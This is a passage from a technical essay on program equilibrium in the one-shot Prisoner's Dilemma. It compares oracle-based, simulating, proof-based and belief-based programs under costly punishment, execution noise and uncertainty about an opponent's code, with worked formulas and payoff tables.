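1. Draw random bits one at a time, as the binary digits of a number u between 0 and 1. After n bits, u lies in a known interval of width 1/2ⁿ.
2. Ask the oracle whether q is above the upper end of the interval. If the answer is yes, u is below q, so cooperate.
3. Ask whether q is above the lower end. If the answer is no, u is above q, so defect.
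4. Otherwise draw another bit and repeat.

A random number u is below q with probability q, so the program cooperates with exactly that probability. Each extra bit halves the chance that the comparison is still undecided, so the procedure ends with probability 1, usually after a few questions. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) states the general result that a program with such an oracle can sample exactly from any distribution over two outcomes that it can compute with the oracle's help.

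A program can also match q exactly with a single simulation, as εGFB does. An oracle gives the program q itself, so the program can apply any continuous response curve to it, including d² or a gentle slope that steepens later. It can do this against another program of the same kind without nested simulations. Jessica Taylor's NicerBot, the oracle-based counterpart of εGFB, still needs its ε. If two copies simply matched each other, any common probability would be consistent, and the oracle would determine which one they play. With ε, the probability p must satisfy p = ε + (1 − ε)p, so p = 1.

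Suppose a program cooperates when the oracle reports that its opponent cooperates with probability above θ. If the opponent's probability is exactly θ, the oracle's answer may be random. The opponent therefore has to cooperate slightly more often than θ to be sure of cooperation in return, whereas DUPOC(k, θ) accepts exactly θ.

No ordinary program can answer every question the oracle can. For a finite set of questions, with a limit on how often the programs involved consult the oracle, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the questions into a game whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers, so a player could compute them. For the general case, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's behaviour, though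 nobody can tell when they have settled. The paper also describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. Different oracles may give different answers where several are consistent, as with the two matching programs.

### A punishment that hurts both sides

The shape of the response curve matters most when punishment is a disaster for everyone. Suppose a player gains 1 by defecting, and the only available punishment takes 20 from each side. Certain punishment would be far more than deterrence requires. An opponent that defects with probability d gains on average

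d − 20f(d)

An unconditional defector loses if f(1) is above 1/20, so a 5% chance of punishment is the break-even point. Each design reaches it differently.

- DUPOC tosses a coin when it finds no proof of full cooperation, and punishes with probability 5%.
- DUPOC with θ = 0.95 lets the opponent gain 0.05 without risk. To keep it from always defecting, 1 − 20s must be at most 0.05, so the punishment probability s is at least 4.75%.
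- A series with thresholds at 1, 0.99, 0.9 and 0 punishes with probabilities of 0, 0.05%, 0.5% and 5%.
- A simulating program punishes with probability (1 − ε)λd, so λ must be at least 1/(20(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.05, this is 5.3%.

The table gives the chance of disaster at these break-even rates. A working threat needs slightly higher ones.

| Design | Opponent defects 1% of the time | 10% | Always |
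|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC with a coin | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| DUPOC with θ = 0.95 and a coin | 0 | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Series of thresholds | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| One simulation | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |

Against an opponent that defects 1% of the time, DUPOC with a coin makes each side lose 20 × 5% = 1 on average, in response to an offence worth 0.01. With the simulating program or the series, each side loses 0.01. DUPOC with a coin is the strongest deterrent against a first small offence, but it also wastes the most if one happens anyway.

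Punishing only after two simulated defections works badly here. At a 5% rate, an opponent that defects with probability d gains d − d², so it does best by defecting half the time. Each side then loses 0.25 on average from the punishment, which still leaves the opponent ahead by 0.25, but not the punisher.

DUPOC with a coin and the series both give their harshest treatment to an opponent whose code the proof search cannot analyse, even if that opponent always cooperates. The series can place it only on the lowest step, with the unconditional defectors, so both sides face a 5% chance of losing 20. The simulating program runs the opponent's code, so it never punishes one that always cooperates.

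## Noise, and punishment by mistake

So far, every program has played the action it chose. Now suppose that an accident flips each chosen action to the other one with probability η, in simulated runs as well as in the real game. Two programs that always choose to cooperate each defect with probability η and earn 3 − 2η on average, or 2.98 at η = 1%. Retaliators can do much worse, because each may punish the other for an accidental defection.

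### The echo in a chain of simulations

Take two copies of the simulating program that punishes with probability λ after it has seen a defection. Let d be the probability that a copy chooses to defect. A simulated run of the other copy shows a defection if that copy chose to defect and no accident happened, or if it chose to cooperate and an accident did happen. The total probability is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d

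A copy chooses to defect if it simulates, sees a defection and then punishes, so

d = (1 − ε)λ(η + (1 − 2η)d)

Solving for d gives

d = (1 − ε)λη / (1 − (1 − ε)λ(1 − 2η))

With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, strict copying (λ = 1) gives d = 0.0095/0.069, or 13.8%. Each copy therefore chooses defection nearly fourteen times as often as the 1% accident rate, and earns 2.71. With λ = 0.4, d falls to 0.6% and each copy earns 2.97.

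Strict copying does so badly because it carries an accidental defection through the whole chain. If an accident turns the innermost program's cooperation into defection, every program after it copies the defection, out to the real move, unless a second accident intervenes. With λ = 0.4, each program passes a defection on only 40% of the time, so a defection gets through three programs in a row about 6% of the time. Accidents deep in the chain therefore hardly affect the real move.

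A smaller ε makes the chain longer, so accidents are more likely. The table shows how often a copy chooses to defect at η = 1%.

| ε | Strict copying (λ = 1) | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6% | 0.56% |
| 0.05 | 13.8% | 0.61% |
| 0.01 | 33.2% | 0.65% |
| 0.001 | 47.6% | 0.66% |

A small ε reduces what a defector can earn, and without noise its only drawback is a longer running time. With noise, it also ruins cooperation between strict copiers.

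Tit for tat, which Oesterheld compares to εGFB, has the same weakness in repeated games. According to *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), a single accident ends mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, who then take turns defecting until the next accident. Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) showed that the strategy's performance drops drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels.

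Grounding softens this result. For strict copying, the formula becomes

d = (1 − ε)η / (ε + 2(1 − ε)η)

If η is much smaller than ε, d is roughly η/ε, so it falls to zero as accidents become rarer. If η is much larger than ε, d is close to one half, however rare accidents are. Each player then earns 2 on average, as two tit-for-tat players do in a very long noisy game. Molander's collapse is therefore the limit in which the chain of simulations never ends.

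In the repeated game, a player who suffers an undeserved defection can respond in the next round. In a program game, each player makes only one real move, so there is no later round in which to respond. If an accident occurs in A's simulations, A defects against B, even though B's own simulations may have contained no accident and B cooperates. Oesterheld told Filan that without shared random numbers, such simulated histories are "complete fiction", because the two programs never went through them together.

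### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity, which he found need not risk exploitation. In a simulating program, generosity means a lower λ, and the question is how low λ can go.

Noise weakens the threat slightly, because it blurs the difference between an opponent that cooperates and one that defects. Suppose an opponent chooses to defect a little more often. Accidents undo some of the extra defections, so its real defection rate rises by only 1 − 2η times the increase. The program sees these defections through one layer of accidents and answers through another, so its own defection rate rises by (1 − 2η)²(1 − ε)λ times the increase. The opponent gains 1 for each of its own extra defections and loses 3 for each of the program's. The threat therefore deters if

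λ > 1/(3(1 − ε)(1 − 2η))

At ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the smallest deterrent rate is 0.358, compared with 0.351 without noise. The table shows the payoffs against programs above this rate.

| Punishment rate λ | A copy earns | An unconditional cooperator earns | An unconditional defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.58 |
| 0.4 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.85 |

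Two strict copiers are no longer in program equilibrium. The best reply to a program that retaliates is never to choose defection, and a strict copier chooses it 13.8% of the time, so either player could earn 0.24 more by switching to a program that always cooperates. But if both players switched, neither program would punish defection, and a defector would earn 3.96.

With λ = 0.4, switching gains only 0.0007. The gain disappears completely at the break-even rate of 0.358, where the opponent earns the same whatever it does. The same knife edge appears in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, which studies repeated games in which players take turns to pay a cost c and give the other a benefit b. With errors, strategies that sustain cooperation exist only if the error rate is below ½(1 − c/b), which is one third for the payoffs here. After a defection, they have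 to forgive with a precisely defined probability. If their reply doesn't depend on their own last move, that probability works out as

1 − c/((1 − 2η)b)

With c = 1, b = 3 and η = 0.01, they punish 34% of defections and forgive the rest. At the break-even rate, the simulating program also punishes a defector 34% of the time, after accounting for its 5% of grounded cooperation.

In practice, narrowly missing the knife-edge condition does little harm. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* models the same kind of error, in which a player does the opposite of what it intends. When such errors are vanishingly rare, almost all of the paper's cooperative strategies for repeated games remain approximate equilibria.

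In games with intermediate degrees of cooperation, a program can also forgive by always answering slightly more cooperatively than its opponent acted, as Oesterheld suggested to Filan. If each reply closes a tenth of the gap to full cooperation, a mistake ten simulations deep has lost about two thirds of its effect when it reaches the real move. The plain Prisoner's Dilemma has no intermediate actions, so a program can forgive there only by randomizing.

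### Remembering who slipped

A program that sees only its opponent's last move can't tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment, so it has to forgive without knowing which one it saw. With a longer memory, a strategy can punish at full strength and still end the echo of retaliation. *CAPRI*, a strategy from *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looks back three rounds. If a player defects by accident during mutual cooperation, the other player defects once in return. The first player cooperates while being punished, and then both cooperate again. CAPRI also has a rule for leaving mutual defection, and it defects in all other situations.

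Cooper and colleagues' history-reconstructing programs have the memory that CAPRI needs. If they ran CAPRI, a copy would choose to defect mainly when its opponent's latest simulated move was an accident. If accidents rarely come close together, it would do so about 1% of the time at η = 1%, compared with 13.8% for strict copying.

Memory makes things worse if the program never forgives. Suppose that both programs use grim trigger and defect forever after any defection in the history. At ε = 0.05, the history has 19 earlier steps on average, with two moves on each. The chance that it contains at least one accident is

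1 − 0.05/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99²) ≈ 27%

which is about twice the defection rate of strict copying.

These figures require each program to store its simulated moves and reuse them. If it ran every step afresh, a simulated opponent might punish an accident that happened only in its own nested simulations, and the punishment would look unprovoked in the outer program's history. But storage doesn't help two different programs agree, because each has its own accidents. In the pirate game, where deterrence takes two lawyers, an accident in pirate 2's simulations may lead him to hire one alone, even with the same random numbers.

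### Proofs and a sudden break

Now suppose the flips apply to DUPOC(k, θ), a proof-based program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least the threshold θ. Under noise, even a program that always chooses to cooperate actually cooperates with probability only 1 − η. Let P be the statement "the program cooperates with its copy with probability at least θ".

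If θ is at most 1 − η, Löb's argument works as before, because a copy that finds a proof of P chooses to cooperate and so makes P true. Both copies therefore always choose to cooperate.

If θ is greater than 1 − η, P is false whatever the program chooses. A sound system cannot prove it, so both copies always choose to defect.

Even slight noise makes plain DUPOC, with θ = 1, defect against its copy and against an unconditional cooperator, because no program cooperates with certainty. CUPOD instead cooperates with everybody, because it punishes only if it can prove that the opponent is certain to defect, and under noise no opponent is. A defector therefore earns 3.96 against it at η = 1%.

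The table shows how often each program chooses to defect against a copy of itself. The simulating programs use ε = 0.05. The series of thresholds is the same as before, with steps at 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

| Noise η | Strict copying | Simulation, λ = 0.4 | Series of thresholds | DUPOC, θ = 0.95 | DUPOC, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 13.8% | 0.6% | 5% | 0 | 100% |
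| 2% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 5% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 32.8% | 2.9% | 5% | 0 | 100% |
| 6% | 34.8% | 3.4% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The simulating programs' payoffs decline smoothly as noise rises, while DUPOC with θ = 0.95 sustains cooperation with a copy of itself up to 5% noise but not above it. Its payoff against the copy falls from 2.90 at 5% noise to 1.12 at 6%. The series loses its thresholds one at a time. At 1% noise its top threshold can no longer be met, but a copy that chooses cooperation 95% of the time still cooperates about 94% of the time, which is enough for the threshold of 0.9.

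A designer who doesn't know η exactly will want to set θ well below 1 − η, but opponents can exploit the gap. With θ = 0.95 and η = 1%, an opponent can deliberately defect 4% of the time without losing DUPOC's cooperation, which raises its payoff from 2.98 to 3.02.

The threshold also has to allow for other retaliators magnifying noise. Even if DUPOC always chooses to cooperate, εGFB sometimes simulates an accidental defection and copies it. With ε = 0.05 and η = 1%, εGFB cooperates 98.1% of the time. DUPOC with θ = 0.99 would cooperate with its own copy but always choose to defect against εGFB, because 98.1% is below its threshold. DUPOC would then earn 1.19 and εGFB 0.96.

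Lacking an allowance is especially harmful when punishment hurts both sides. In the earlier game, where each punishment takes 20 from both players, DUPOC with a coin punishes everybody 5% of the time at any noise level, so each side loses 1 on average even if the opponent always chooses to cooperate. The simulating program, which needs a rate λ of 5.3%, punishes such an opponent only when it has simulated an accident. At η = 1%, that happens 0.05% of the time, and each side loses 0.01 on average.

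All this assumes that the proof covers the accidents. A proof can instead cover only the action that the opponent's code chooses. Plain DUPOC then works as well as it does without noise, and two copies earn 2.98 with no allowance for an opponent to exploit. A simulating program can get the same protection by running its simulations on a machine that makes no errors. Both methods work only if the errors happen outside the code, such as in the hardware. If the opponent's code itself cooperates or defects at random, the randomness is part of what the code chooses, and a proof-based program has to accept a probability of cooperation below 1 or reject the opponent.

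### PrudentBot and the grounding line

εGFB has an error of this kind in its own code. To a program that checks whether εGFB punishes defectors, its grounding line looks like a punishment that sometimes fails.

PrudentBot makes such a check. In Oesterheld's version, the threshold θ applies to the probability with which the opponent provably punishes an unconditional defector. Without execution noise, there are two cases:

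- If θ is greater than 1 − ε, εGFB fails the test. PrudentBot defects, and εGFB cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection.
- If θ is at most 1 − ε, εGFB passes. PrudentBot then treats it as DUPOC would, and both cooperate.

With ε = 0.1, a threshold of 0.95 gives PrudentBot 1.3 and εGFB 0.9, while a threshold of 0.9 gives each of them 3.

Oesterheld's Proposition 10 treats the borderline case θ = 1 − ε as defection, but its proof and the paper's main theorem treat it as cooperation. The proof and theorem are correct, because εGFB defects with exactly the required probability in that case.

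Execution noise makes it harder to choose the right threshold θ for PrudentBot. With ε = 0.05 and η = 1%, εGFB defects against an unconditional defector 93% of the time, while the milder program with λ = 0.4 does so only 38% of the time. A PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 would accept εGFB and reject the milder program, even though the milder program also deters and cooperates far better under noise. PrudentBot would need a θ of about one third to accept every program whose threat deters. Under noise, PrudentBot's other test, which checks whether the opponent cooperates with it, also needs a threshold below 1.

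### Uncertainty about the code

A program that estimates its opponent's behaviour from a few runs adds sampling error to the noise. At η = 1%, ten runs of an unconditional cooperator show at least one defection about 10% of the time. The belief-based programs of Duclaux and colleagues, such as TauDupocBot, handle uncertainty about the opponent's identity instead. They cooperate if their belief gives a weight of at least α, the caution parameter, to opponents they can trust.

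In their experiments, the belief puts the most weight on programs that resemble the actual opponent. They measured resemblance in two ways. Behavioural distance is the number of opponents in their eight-program library against which two programs act differently. Syntactic distance is the number of changes needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program. A temperature setting controls how sharply the belief concentrates on the nearest programs.

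Transparency t is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. The belief gives no information about the opponent at t = 0 and identifies it at t = 1. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so at t = 0.48 about 1.56 bits remain on average, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between three equally likely programs.

Duclaux and colleagues raised the transparency t in steps of 0.01. At each step, they computed the equilibria and also simulated populations in which successful programs spread. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

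| Caution α | Behavioural distance | Syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

As transparency (t) rises, full cooperation appears as abruptly as DUPOC's cooperation breaks down under noise. With behavioural distance and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at all levels of transparency, but no population ended there once full cooperation was also an equilibrium.

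Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges with behavioural distance, such as t = 0.13 to 0.15 at α = 0.8. In these ranges, populations cycled among the belief versions of DUPOC, CUPOD, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

A caution α of 1 has the same flaw as a threshold θ of 1. At any transparency below 1, the belief gives some weight to every program in the library, including the unconditional defector. TauDupocBot can never prove that the defector cooperates, so with α = 1 it never cooperates.

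The sharp thresholds also depend on the open problem about proof lengths. The results above assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit into the budget. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at high levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

Setting α below 1 exposes TauDupocBot to exploitation. If its beliefs are accurate and α = 0.8, up to one in five of the opponents it cooperates with may be programs whose cooperation it could not prove. The other four in five may also defect, because TauDupocBot's proofs assume that the opponent recognizes it, while in the real game the opponent has only a belief about which program it faces. An opponent that also uses α = 0.8 but puts only 70% weight on programs it can trust will defect, even if TauDupocBot has correctly proved that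 this opponent would cooperate under full information.
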